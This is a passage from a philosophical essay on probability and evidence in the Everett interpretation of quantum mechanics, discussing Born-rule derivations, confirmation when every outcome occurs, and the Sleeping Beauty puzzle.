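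The case against counting branches depends mostly on branching indifference. Saunders defends it with the maxim that "ought" implies "can", arguing that nobody could manage her life by keeping track of branching, because it goes on everywhere all the time. This is persuasive as practical advice, but a person who believed that the number of her successors mattered might conclude only that her situation was hopeless. Tappenden hoped to do without principles like diachronic consistency, which Sebens and Carroll reject because of cases in which people are duplicated.

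Steeger and Read, following the critic Mandolesi, raise a technical problem with the erasure axiom. The axiom allows each of two successors to erase her own record in a way that leaves both in exactly the same state. If they did so at the same time, the combined process would carry two different states to the same state, which quantum evolution never does. Steeger and Read propose dropping erasure and requiring only that the two final states be symmetrical, which is enough for the equal-weight case.

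Other critics think the derivation is circular. It starts from branches, which physicists identify through decoherence, and decoherence involves ignoring very small terms in the quantum state. The usual justification is that these terms represent something improbable, which relies on the Born rule. Saunders answers that physicists can describe where amplitudes are concentrated without calling them probabilities, and can check whether a pointer's position depends on the small terms by including the pointer in the calculation. Steeger and Read add that a branch counts as isolated if its own state alone determines its future. Neither answer mentions probability, so the derivation is not outright circular. But real branches satisfy Steeger and Read's definition only approximately, and an Everettian still has to explain why small departures from it don't matter.

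### What happens elsewhere

Sebens and Carroll instead start from what Hydra's successors should believe. Their Epistemic Separability Principle concerns several observers who have identical experiences, any of whom might wonder which one she is. Under this principle, her credences should depend only on the parts of the universe where those observers are located. Changes elsewhere should not affect her credences unless new copies appear there. In Once-or-Twice, the principle implies that Alice should ignore Bob's measurement.

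The principle also yields numbers. Suppose that Alice's measurement has equal weights and that a second display shows a heart if the result is UP and a diamond if it is DOWN. Compare this with a second wiring, in which DOWN produces the heart. When Alice wonders about the result, the second display is part of the environment, so her credence in DOWN should be the same under either wiring. When she wonders about the second display, the first is part of the environment, so her credence in the heart should be the same too. Writing *P*₁ and *P*₂ for her credences under the two wirings, we get

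*P*₁(UP) = *P*₁(heart) = *P*₂(heart) = *P*₂(DOWN) = *P*₁(DOWN)

and each must be one half. For weights of 2/3 and 1/3, Sebens and Carroll divide the larger branch as before. A stronger version of the principle also gives Dr Evil his one half, since swapping two identical bases changes nothing. They can therefore explain why counting copies is right for him and wrong for Alice.

A supporter of counting can object to treating Bob's measurement as a change elsewhere, because it turns one of the Alices into two. The principle does not apply when a new Dr Evil appears on Neptune, so arguably it should not apply here either. Sebens and Carroll reply that if the principle applied to Dr Evil, he would have to give the newcomer a credence of zero, whereas Alice can give every copy of herself some credence. They accept that Bob's measurement "could conceivably turn out to be relevant", and call their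 derivation provisional.

The physicist Adrian Kent doubts that there are two Alices at all. In *Does it Make Sense to Speak of Self-Locating Uncertainty* (2014), Kent points out that we can write the state before she looks in two ways:

|Alice⟩ (|UP⟩ + |DOWN⟩) = |Alice⟩|UP⟩ + |Alice⟩|DOWN⟩

Her name appears twice on the right-hand side, but the equation describes a single physical state. It is at least as natural to read it as describing one observer who has not yet interacted with the apparatus and has no location to be uncertain about. Kent adds that if branches are only a convenient way of dividing up the state, it is unclear how there could be a fact about which branch she is on. Sebens and Carroll had chosen to say that everything branches whenever anything does, and accepted that events in the Andromeda galaxy are probably splitting observers on Earth.

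Kent's objection is less serious if the result has already affected Alice's body in some way she cannot notice, because there are then two physically different women. But McQueen and Vaidman argued in 2019 that the derivation fails in this case, and Steeger and Read find their argument convincing. The step about the heart requires Alice and the second display, taken together, to be in the same state under both wirings. Once the result has affected her, the heart appears with the Alice affected by UP under one wiring and with the Alice affected by DOWN under the other. The proof therefore works only while it is doubtful that there are two Alices. Steeger and Read think Sebens and Carroll could avoid this problem by requiring symmetrical states rather than identical ones.

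### An appeal to locality

McQueen and Vaidman's argument, which Steeger and Read quote at length, begins with a particle in a superposition of three places, A, B and C, spaced evenly around a circle. The amplitudes are equal, and each place has an identical detector. The arrangement looks the same after a third of a turn, so an observer who does not know which detector has clicked on her branch should give each place a probability of 1/3.

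McQueen and Vaidman then assume that what happens in a region depends only on the quantum state there and immediately around it. The probability of finding the particle at A must therefore remain 1/3 if someone far away brings the rest of the particle together at B, where the weight becomes 2/3. An observer who counted branches would raise the probability at A to 1/2, and people at B could use the change to send a signal. To cover spin, they transfer the spin state to a particle's position and measure that.

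Locality is better established than anything in Wallace's list, and it gives a physical reason for what Sebens and Carroll had to assume. But locality concerns what happens, and in Everett's theory a detector clicks at A on one branch whatever anyone believes. The probability of 1/3 concerns which observer someone is. Locality can show that this probability should be independent of distant events only if there is such a probability.

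### One mind until the bell rings

Tappenden's 2017 paper offers a way to accept Kent's reading, because it relies on Tappenden's idea that identical brains share a single mind. A speaker in one of Leibniz's dialogues calls the same idea "a manifest absurdity". Tappenden later compared a mind to a sentence with several written copies, and imagined a woman whose mind spans two identical rooms. Each room has a closed box, with a left-hand glove in one box and a right-hand glove in the other. She sees a single box, and the glove inside it is neither left-handed nor right-handed. When she opens it, she divides into a woman who finds a left-hand glove and a woman who finds a right-hand one.

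Blindfolded Hydra is in a similar position. After the measurement her brain is in a superposition, but she perceives nothing that differs between the branches, so she has not divided and the apparatus in front of her shows no definite result. The betting argument relied on two women, each ignorant of her result, but here there is only one. Tappenden therefore adds a bell that rings on the UP branch and a whistle that blows on the DOWN branch, without telling Hydra which sound goes with which result. The sounds divide her into two successors, who each hear one sound but do not know which branch they are on.

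Tappenden argues that this account entails the Epistemic Separability Principle. When Bob makes his measurement, Alice gains another body but there is still only one Alice. The amplitudes of her own device have not changed, so she has no reason to revise her expectations. He applies the same reasoning to McQueen and Vaidman's locality principle. The account explains why there are no separate people to count in Once-or-Twice, but not why weight should replace counting. Tappenden says that a Dr Evil with one body on the moon and two on Earth is a single man who should be two-thirds confident of seeing Earth when he opens the door. He reaches this figure by treating the proportion of bodies as if it were an objective probability. After Bob's measurement, Alice has two bodies on the UP branch and one on the DOWN branch, so the same method would give UP two thirds. To get one half, Tappenden has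 to say that amplitude matters for quantum copies and number for ordinary ones, which doesn't follow from the copies sharing a mind.

### Postulating the weights again

In his paper on wave mechanics, Tappenden postulates that relative branch weight is objective probability, which makes the derivations optional. If any of them succeeds, it justifies the Principal Principle by showing that credences should match relative branch weights, which he takes to be the objective probabilities.

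Tappenden also argues that uncertainty before the measurement is coherent, though dispensable. He imagines many matching universes in which measurement outcomes really are a matter of chance, and 70% of them show UP. If identical brains share a mind, these universes contain a single observer, who divides when the results come in, rather than one observer each. Her thoughts are the same whether we count one observer or many, and they include a credence of 0.7 in seeing UP. Tappenden concludes that a person can attach probabilities to outcomes that all occur. The example is less helpful than it looks, because chance explains the 70% in those universes. Nothing comparable explains it in Everett's world, so Tappenden has to rely on his postulate there.

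Baxter (2026), in *Does Probability Require a Single History?*, makes nearly the same postulate without the shared minds. Baxter accepts that the probability that someone will record UP is 1. The 0.7 is the probability that a later observer will find that her own record is UP. Baxter compares this to dealing the four aces to four players, where the ace of spades is certain to be dealt and each player has a one-in-four chance of getting it. The cases differ because there are four players before the deal but only one Hydra before the measurement, and because the cards are shuffled and the branches are not. Baxter grants these differences and replies that the postulate takes the place of the shuffle. This is clearer than Tappenden's version, in which UP has a 0.7 probability of occurring although it is certain to occur on one of the branches.

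Steeger and Read (2025, revised February 2026) think that uncertainty has received too much attention. They borrow an example about a factory that makes cubes with sides between 4 and 5 cm long. Someone who knows nothing else might treat all lengths as equally likely and estimate the side at 4.5 cm, or all areas as equally likely and estimate each face at 20.5 cm². No cube fits both estimates, and to choose between them she needs to know how the factory works, for instance that it begins by cutting a rod to length. Steeger and Read argue that chances in Everett's theory likewise depend on the physical facts about isolated branches, and that two branches must have equal chances if a symmetry exchanges them while leaving the whole state unchanged. If this is right, Hydra's blindfold may give her something to be uncertain about, but it doesn't affect whether her credence should be 0.7 or 0.5.

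Steeger and Read assume that branches have chances, and use symmetry to find out what those chances are. In *Against Many Worlds*, Adlam and Barandes (2026) deny that an Everettian is entitled to this assumption. If 43 of the 100 marbles in a jar are red, 43% is a fraction, and it becomes a probability only when someone draws a marble by a suitable process. Everett's theory has no process that picks out a branch. Adlam and Barandes argue that no derivation can overcome this, because a conclusion about probability needs a premise about probability, and any extra principle that provided one would either conflict with the theory's physics or lack justification. They also reject postulating branch probabilities directly. A physicist who derives tables and chairs from chemistry cannot then add an axiom that they are yellow, and branches, likewise, are not among the basic ingredients of Everett's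 theory.

Baxter answers that the colour of a chair is a further physical fact, whereas the quantum state already fixes the weight of each record and the postulate only interprets it. As for the marbles, Baxter replies that a process that selected a single result could follow any distribution, and that collapse theories get 0.7 by postulating it. This is right, and to that extent Tappenden's original comparison with collapse holds. But a collapse theory gives 0.7 as the probability that the atom goes up, whether or not anyone sees it, while Baxter's 0.7 is a probability about the records of later observers. Hydra knows that both records will exist and that both observers will continue her, so a critic who thinks that probability requires selection will say that the postulate merely relabels a weight as a chance.

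## How a result can count as evidence when every result occurs

Suppose new equipment would let Hydra test quantum electrodynamics, the quantum theory of light and charged particles, to one more decimal place. The test would be expensive, and experiments have already confirmed the theory very accurately. In the last part of his 2008 draft, Tappenden asks why an Everettian should bother to run it. Hydra would be counting how often certain particle interactions occur, and she already knows that every frequency the theory allows will occur on some branch.

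Tappenden needs to show that an Everettian could have grounds for giving up quantum mechanics itself. He is not asking whether the test would favour Everett over a theory in which the quantum state collapses. He thinks any good reasons for accepting Everett have to do with realism in physics rather than with experiments of this kind.

### One branch in a billion

A physicist who believes in collapse treats some frequencies as evidence against the theory because the theory makes them very improbable, though not impossible. Scientists have to agree on how improbable a result must be to count against the theory, but Tappenden assumes that they would all count a result with a probability of one in a billion. In Everett's version, such a result occurs on a branch whose weight is one billionth. Tappenden calls this branch MAVERICK and the observer on it HydraMAVERICK.

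If she starts out blindfolded, her credence that she is on MAVERICK should be one in a billion under the Born–Vaidman rule, which sets an ignorant observer's credences equal to the branch weights. She then removes the blindfold and sees the MAVERICK result. Tappenden thinks she would be reasoning badly if she told herself that somebody had to be on this branch and she happens to be the one. If a stone in the road suddenly jumped into the air, its atoms might all have happened to move upwards at once, but nobody should believe that without further evidence. HydraMAVERICK should likewise conclude that quantum mechanics is wrong. She is mistaken, because quantum mechanics is true in the story, but any other conclusion would be irrational.

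Hydra can foresee this before the experiment. On stage theory she *will be* HydraMAVERICK, so she expects that on one branch she will reasonably reject a theory she now accepts. HydraMAVERICK may remember making this prediction, but the prediction doesn't help her, because it relied on the theory that her results give her reason to doubt. It is likelier that the world does not branch, or that it does and her branch has much greater weight than the theory predicts.

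Because the predicted weight could be wrong, an observer can be uncertain about the weight of her own branch, a kind of uncertainty that Tappenden believes nobody had recognised. HydraMAVERICK can see her result, so she is no longer ignorant in Vaidman's sense, but she still doesn't know her branch's weight. The same is true of less unlucky observers. If Hydra predicted a weight of 0.7 for UP, HydraUP cannot conclude from seeing UP that her branch has that weight, but can only judge it highly probable. There is no known way to measure the weight directly. This may be because quantum theory is linear, so multiplying a whole branch by a constant changes nothing that happens on it, and an instrument there would give the same reading.

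This uncertainty is less novel than Tappenden suggests. If Hydra were certain of quantum mechanics and of how she had prepared her atoms, HydraUP could calculate the weight as soon as she saw the result, so her doubt about the weight is a doubt about the theory or the preparation. Doubt about a chance is similar, since nobody can inspect the chance of a single coin toss either. But the similarity helps Tappenden, because it means HydraMAVERICK reasons about weights much as other physicists reason about chances.

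Tappenden gives Hydra several reasons to run the test. She is not certain that Everett is right, and the results may persuade her to abandon quantum mechanics and Everett with it. If quantum mechanics holds at the next decimal place, she will confirm it on branches that together have nearly all the weight. If she stays at home, she will remain ignorant. The combined weight of those branches reassures her only if weight should guide her before the measurement, which depends on his betting argument. A critic who rejects that argument will say that HydraMAVERICK is as much Hydra's successor as anyone, and that the experiment misleads her.

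### How far her credence should fall

A low probability is not enough to discredit a theory. Thirty tosses of a fair coin always produce some sequence that had a probability of about one in a billion, and nobody concludes that the coin is biased. It also matters how probable the result would be if a rival theory were true. Bayes' rule takes both into account. As an illustration, with invented numbers that are not Tappenden's, suppose that Hydra has a credence of 0.99 in quantum mechanics and 0.01 in a rival theory without branching, which gives the MAVERICK result a probability of 0.01. After seeing that result, her credence in quantum mechanics should be

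(0.99 × 10⁻⁹) / (0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 0.01) ≈ 0.00001

Even if the rival were much less successful, HydraMAVERICK should still think quantum mechanics more likely false than true, as long as the rival gave the result a probability of more than about one in ten million.

But an Everettian might say that the probability of the evidence was 1, because someone was sure to see MAVERICK. The calculation then becomes

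(0.99 × 1) / (0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.01) ≈ 0.9999

A result that should have discredited the theory now supports it, and so would any other result that the rival did not predict with certainty. Bradley (2010), in *Confirmation in a Branching World*, remarks that the ancients could have found overwhelming evidence for many worlds by thinking of the idea and watching the weather. Starting with a low credence in Everett's theory would hardly avoid this problem. Wilson (2014), in *Everettian Confirmation and Sleeping Beauty*, notes that decoherence takes around 10⁻²⁰ seconds, and branching is therefore so frequent that the initial credence would have to be well below 10⁻²⁰.

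Bradley argues that an observer who sees UP learns more than "there is a branch where UP occurs", because she also learns that UP occurs on *this* branch. Suppose UP and DOWN have equal weights, and the observer has branched but not yet looked. Her credence that she will see UP is one half whether Everett is right or the state collapses, so seeing UP favours neither theory. For seeing UP to have a probability of 1 if Everett is right, we would have to assume that she was bound to be on the UP branch if there was one, perhaps because nobody could survive on the other. But then seeing DOWN would refute Everett. For every result to support the theory, she would have to be bound to see UP and also bound to see DOWN, which is impossible because an observer on one branch sees only one of them.

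Bradley's observer is in the same position as Tappenden's blindfolded women, and the 10⁻⁹ in the first calculation is HydraMAVERICK's credence before she looks. Bradley uses Elga's principle of indifference to defend a credence of one half and sets unequal weights aside, so his argument does not provide the 10⁻⁹. Wilson appeals to the symmetry of the equal-weight case. Tappenden still needs the Born–Vaidman rule to set the credence for a branch of weight one billionth.

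Bradley relates the case of an experimenter who looks at once to the familiar puzzle of how a fact can support a theory for someone who already knows it. One common answer is to ask what credences that person would have had without knowing the fact. This fits well with Tappenden's claim that the possibility of ignorance is enough.

### Evidence without uncertainty

Greaves and Myrvold, whose accounts don't rely on uncertainty, start before the measurement. Greaves points out that no rational person is certain of any physical theory, so Hydra needs attitudes towards several theories and the branches that each would produce. Her preferences among bets determine a number for every branch, called a quasi-credence. It works like a credence when she makes decisions, but for branches within one theory it can be Greaves's caring measure. When she sees a result, she drops the branches where it does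 not occur and rescales the remaining numbers so that they add up to 1.

With the numbers above, the quasi-credence for MAVERICK is 0.99 × 10⁻⁹ on quantum mechanics and 10⁻⁴ on the rival. Rescaling gives 0.00001 for quantum mechanics, as before. Greaves and Myrvold (2008), in *Everett and evidence*, insist that such an account must not assume Everett's theory, since the evidence for quantum mechanics is in question. They conclude that statistics can support a branching theory in the same way that they support an ordinary theory of chance.

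The two accounts reach the same figure from different assumptions. Tappenden assumes that an ignorant observer should set her credences by weight. Greaves assumes that rational preferences already follow the weights, and argues that the usual reasons for updating beliefs by Bayes' rule then apply to quasi-credences too. Her account has the advantage that Hydra can use it, before she branches, to work out how to respond to each result. Bradley observes that she cannot use ordinary credences for this, because she is not yet on any of the later branches. In his dissertation, *Bayesianism and Self-Locating Beliefs or Tom Bayes Meets John Perry* (2007), Bradley treats Vaidman's approach and Greaves's as complementary.

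On Tappenden's account, HydraMAVERICK doubts the theory because, if it were true, she would almost certainly have seen something else. This is a better reason than she would have if quasi-credences measured concern. Her reason would then be that Hydra would have cared very little about her if the theory were true, which seems irrelevant to whether it is true.

### Adlam's objection

Adlam (2015), in *The Problem of Confirmation in the Everett Interpretation*, argues that no result could support Everettian quantum mechanics over another theory that allows the same result. If Everett is right, an observer who sees UP learns only where she is in a world that contains both results. Adlam adds the Relevance-Limiting Thesis, the principle that someone who learns only where she is should not change her mind about what the world is like. So seeing UP should not make the observer more confident that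 Everett is right.

Adlam supports this with an example from the philosopher John Leslie. Someone divides a hundred women into groups of 95 and 5, and tosses a coin to decide which group to call Heads. If we learn that Liz is in the Heads group, we should be 95% confident that it is the larger one. If we learn only that one of the women in the Heads group is in the Heads group, we have learnt nothing. To have evidence of this sort, we must be able to pick out the observer without relying on what she observed. Adlam argues that we cannot pick out Hydra's successors in this way before the measurement, and cites Tappenden's own objection to Saunders and Wallace.

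Adlam accepts that after the measurement a thought occurs on a particular branch, which settles whom the thinker means by "I". A blindfolded successor can therefore ask about her own result, much as we can ask about Liz's group. Liz's case also counts against the Relevance-Limiting Thesis. If she has forgotten her name and finds a Heads badge on her coat, she has learnt only which group she is in, yet she should still be 95% confident that it is the larger one. Bradley's dissertation defends a weaker thesis that allows this. It applies only when someone knew all along what she was going to learn, like a passenger on a rollercoaster who can see the top of the loop ahead. *The Case for the Everett Multiverse* (2026) suggests that in a branching world, almost all our beliefs apart from those about fundamental physics concern our location among the branches. If so, Adlam's stronger thesis would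 imply that almost nothing we observe is evidence about fundamental physics.

Adlam defends the thesis by arguing that the alternatives have absurd consequences. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.01 that a machine is repeatedly duplicating her brain. One proposed rule gives every copy as much credence as the original and then rescales. After ten doublings there would be 1,024 copies, and her credence in the machine would have risen to

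(1,024 × 0.01) / (1,024 × 0.01 + 0.99) ≈ 0.91

Adlam thinks updating by branch weight has the same fault, but it is hard to see why. Ten rounds of equal branching also produce 1,024 observers, but each branch has only 1/1,024 of the original weight, so together the observers still receive a credence of 0.01.

Adlam's remaining point is harder to answer. The Principal Principle ties credence to chance, and Adlam takes it to be part of what "chance" means. Weight is a physical quantity, and nothing about what anyone should believe follows from its definition. Some observers see frequencies that match the weights and others do not, and nothing in Everett's theory puts us in the first group. Adlam concludes that even those who arrive at the right theory do so by accident.

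Tappenden can reply that observers like HydraMAVERICK have very little total weight. But this makes it unlikely that *we* are among them only if credences should follow weights, so he would be assuming the link that Adlam wants him to establish. Assuming the Born–Vaidman rule does not guarantee that quantum mechanics will pass its tests, because the same rule leads HydraMAVERICK to reject the theory. Adlam shows that the rule needs a defence, but would also have to show that no defence is possible to establish that Everettian evidence cannot support quantum mechanics.

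### Sleeping Beauty

Elga's Sleeping Beauty puzzle raises a further difficulty. Researchers put a woman, Beauty, to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, and in between they give her a drug that makes her forget the first waking. When she wakes, she doesn't know which day it is. How confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

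One answer is 1/2, because the coin is fair and she always knew that she would wake up. The more popular answer is 1/3, because if the researchers repeated the experiment a thousand times, about 500 wakings would follow heads and 1,000 would follow tails. Elga also argued that the researchers could wait until Monday night to toss the coin, since they would wake her on Monday in any case. If she learnt that it was Monday, she should therefore give heads and tails equal credence. Given tails, she has no reason to think Monday more likely than Tuesday. Heads on Monday, tails on Monday and tails on Tuesday are then equally probable, so the probability of heads is 1/3.

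Peter Lewis (2006), in *Quantum Sleeping Beauty*, argued that an Everettian must answer 1/2. After tails, Beauty's two wakings resemble Hydra's blindfolded successors. Each continues the earlier woman, neither remembers the other, and neither knows which she is. Before an equally weighted measurement, Everettians treat UP and DOWN as if only one would occur, each with a chance of one half. Lewis says they should treat Monday and Tuesday the same way, as if a second coin decided on which day Beauty would wake. She would then wake once however the first coin landed, so she would learn nothing about it from waking. Lewis thinks it is enough that Everettians *act* as if they were uncertain, so his argument also applies to Tappenden's Hydra.

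In *A thirder and an Everettian*, Papineau and Durà-Vilà reply that a measurement produces two branches, whereas tails leads to one branch that contains both days. Beauty should therefore be certain on Sunday that, if the coin lands tails, she will wake on both. They admit that Vaidman's approach would strengthen the parallel, because it derives Hydra's probabilities from her successors' ignorance, and Beauty will be ignorant too. If it does, they say, Everettians should prefer another approach. They thank Tappenden for discussing the paper, but his own draft does not connect the puzzle with evidence for Everett.

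The difference between days and branches matters because waking someone on two days doesn't divide weight the way branching does. *Quantum Sleeping Beauty and the Multiverse* (2014) uses Sebens and Carroll's principle to give each possible observer a credence proportional to the weight of her branch. Suppose a spin measurement with two equally weighted outcomes, UP and DOWN, replaces the coin. The single waking after DOWN has weight 1/2, and so does each of the two wakings after UP, so Beauty's credence in DOWN is 1/3. If a second such measurement instead decides whether she wakes on Monday or Tuesday after UP, those two wakings are on separate branches of weight 1/4 each, and her credence in DOWN is 1/2.

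Betting by weight gives the same answers. Suppose that at every waking Beauty wins 1 if the result was DOWN and loses 1 if it was UP. In the original version she loses twice on the UP branch, so on Sunday the bets are worth ½ × 1 − ½ × 2 = −½. With the second measurement, she loses only once on each of the two smaller branches, so the bets are worth ½ − ¼ − ¼ = 0. Lewis notes that Beauty's days have nothing like branch weights, but thinks this doesn't affect whether she can have probabilities on Sunday. It does affect what those probabilities should be, because each day has the full weight of its branch.

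Bradley agrees with Lewis that Everettians should answer 1/2, but he thinks this is good news for them. He uses the parallel to argue against people who answer 1/3. If Beauty's waking supports tails because tails brings more wakings, then it seems branching should support Everett's theory because it brings more observers. Evidence for many worlds would again be far too easy to find.

Wilson accepts Bradley's account of evidence in Everett's theory, but answers 1/3 to the puzzle and denies that the parallel holds. On Sunday, Beauty knows that the coin toss is a matter of chance and has no inside information about it. When she wakes, it might be Tuesday, in which case the coin must have landed tails, so she can no longer be sure that she should match her credence to the chance. An observer who branches loses nothing comparable, because no chance process determines whether Everett's theory is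 true.

In *Everettian Confirmation and Sleeping Beauty*, a reply to Wilson's paper of the same title, Bradley (2014) doubts that chance could make this difference. Suppose Beauty's wakings depend on whether the number of visible stars is odd or even, and she starts with credence one half in each. It would be strange if her answer changed just because there was no coin. Or suppose God tossed a coin to decide whether to create a collapsing world or a branching one. By Wilson's reasoning, branching would then support Everett, but not if God had chosen in some other way.

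Bradley's reply is convincing, but an Everettian can resist the parallel more simply by using weights. Suppose Hydra gives Everett and collapse a credence of one half each, and divides Everett's half between her successors by weight. If a measurement has two equally weighted outcomes, each successor gets one quarter, and the total for Everett is still one half. Further branching divides the quarters but doesn't change the total. An Everettian who sets credences this way can answer 1/3 to Beauty's puzzle without treating every change in the weather as evidence for many worlds.
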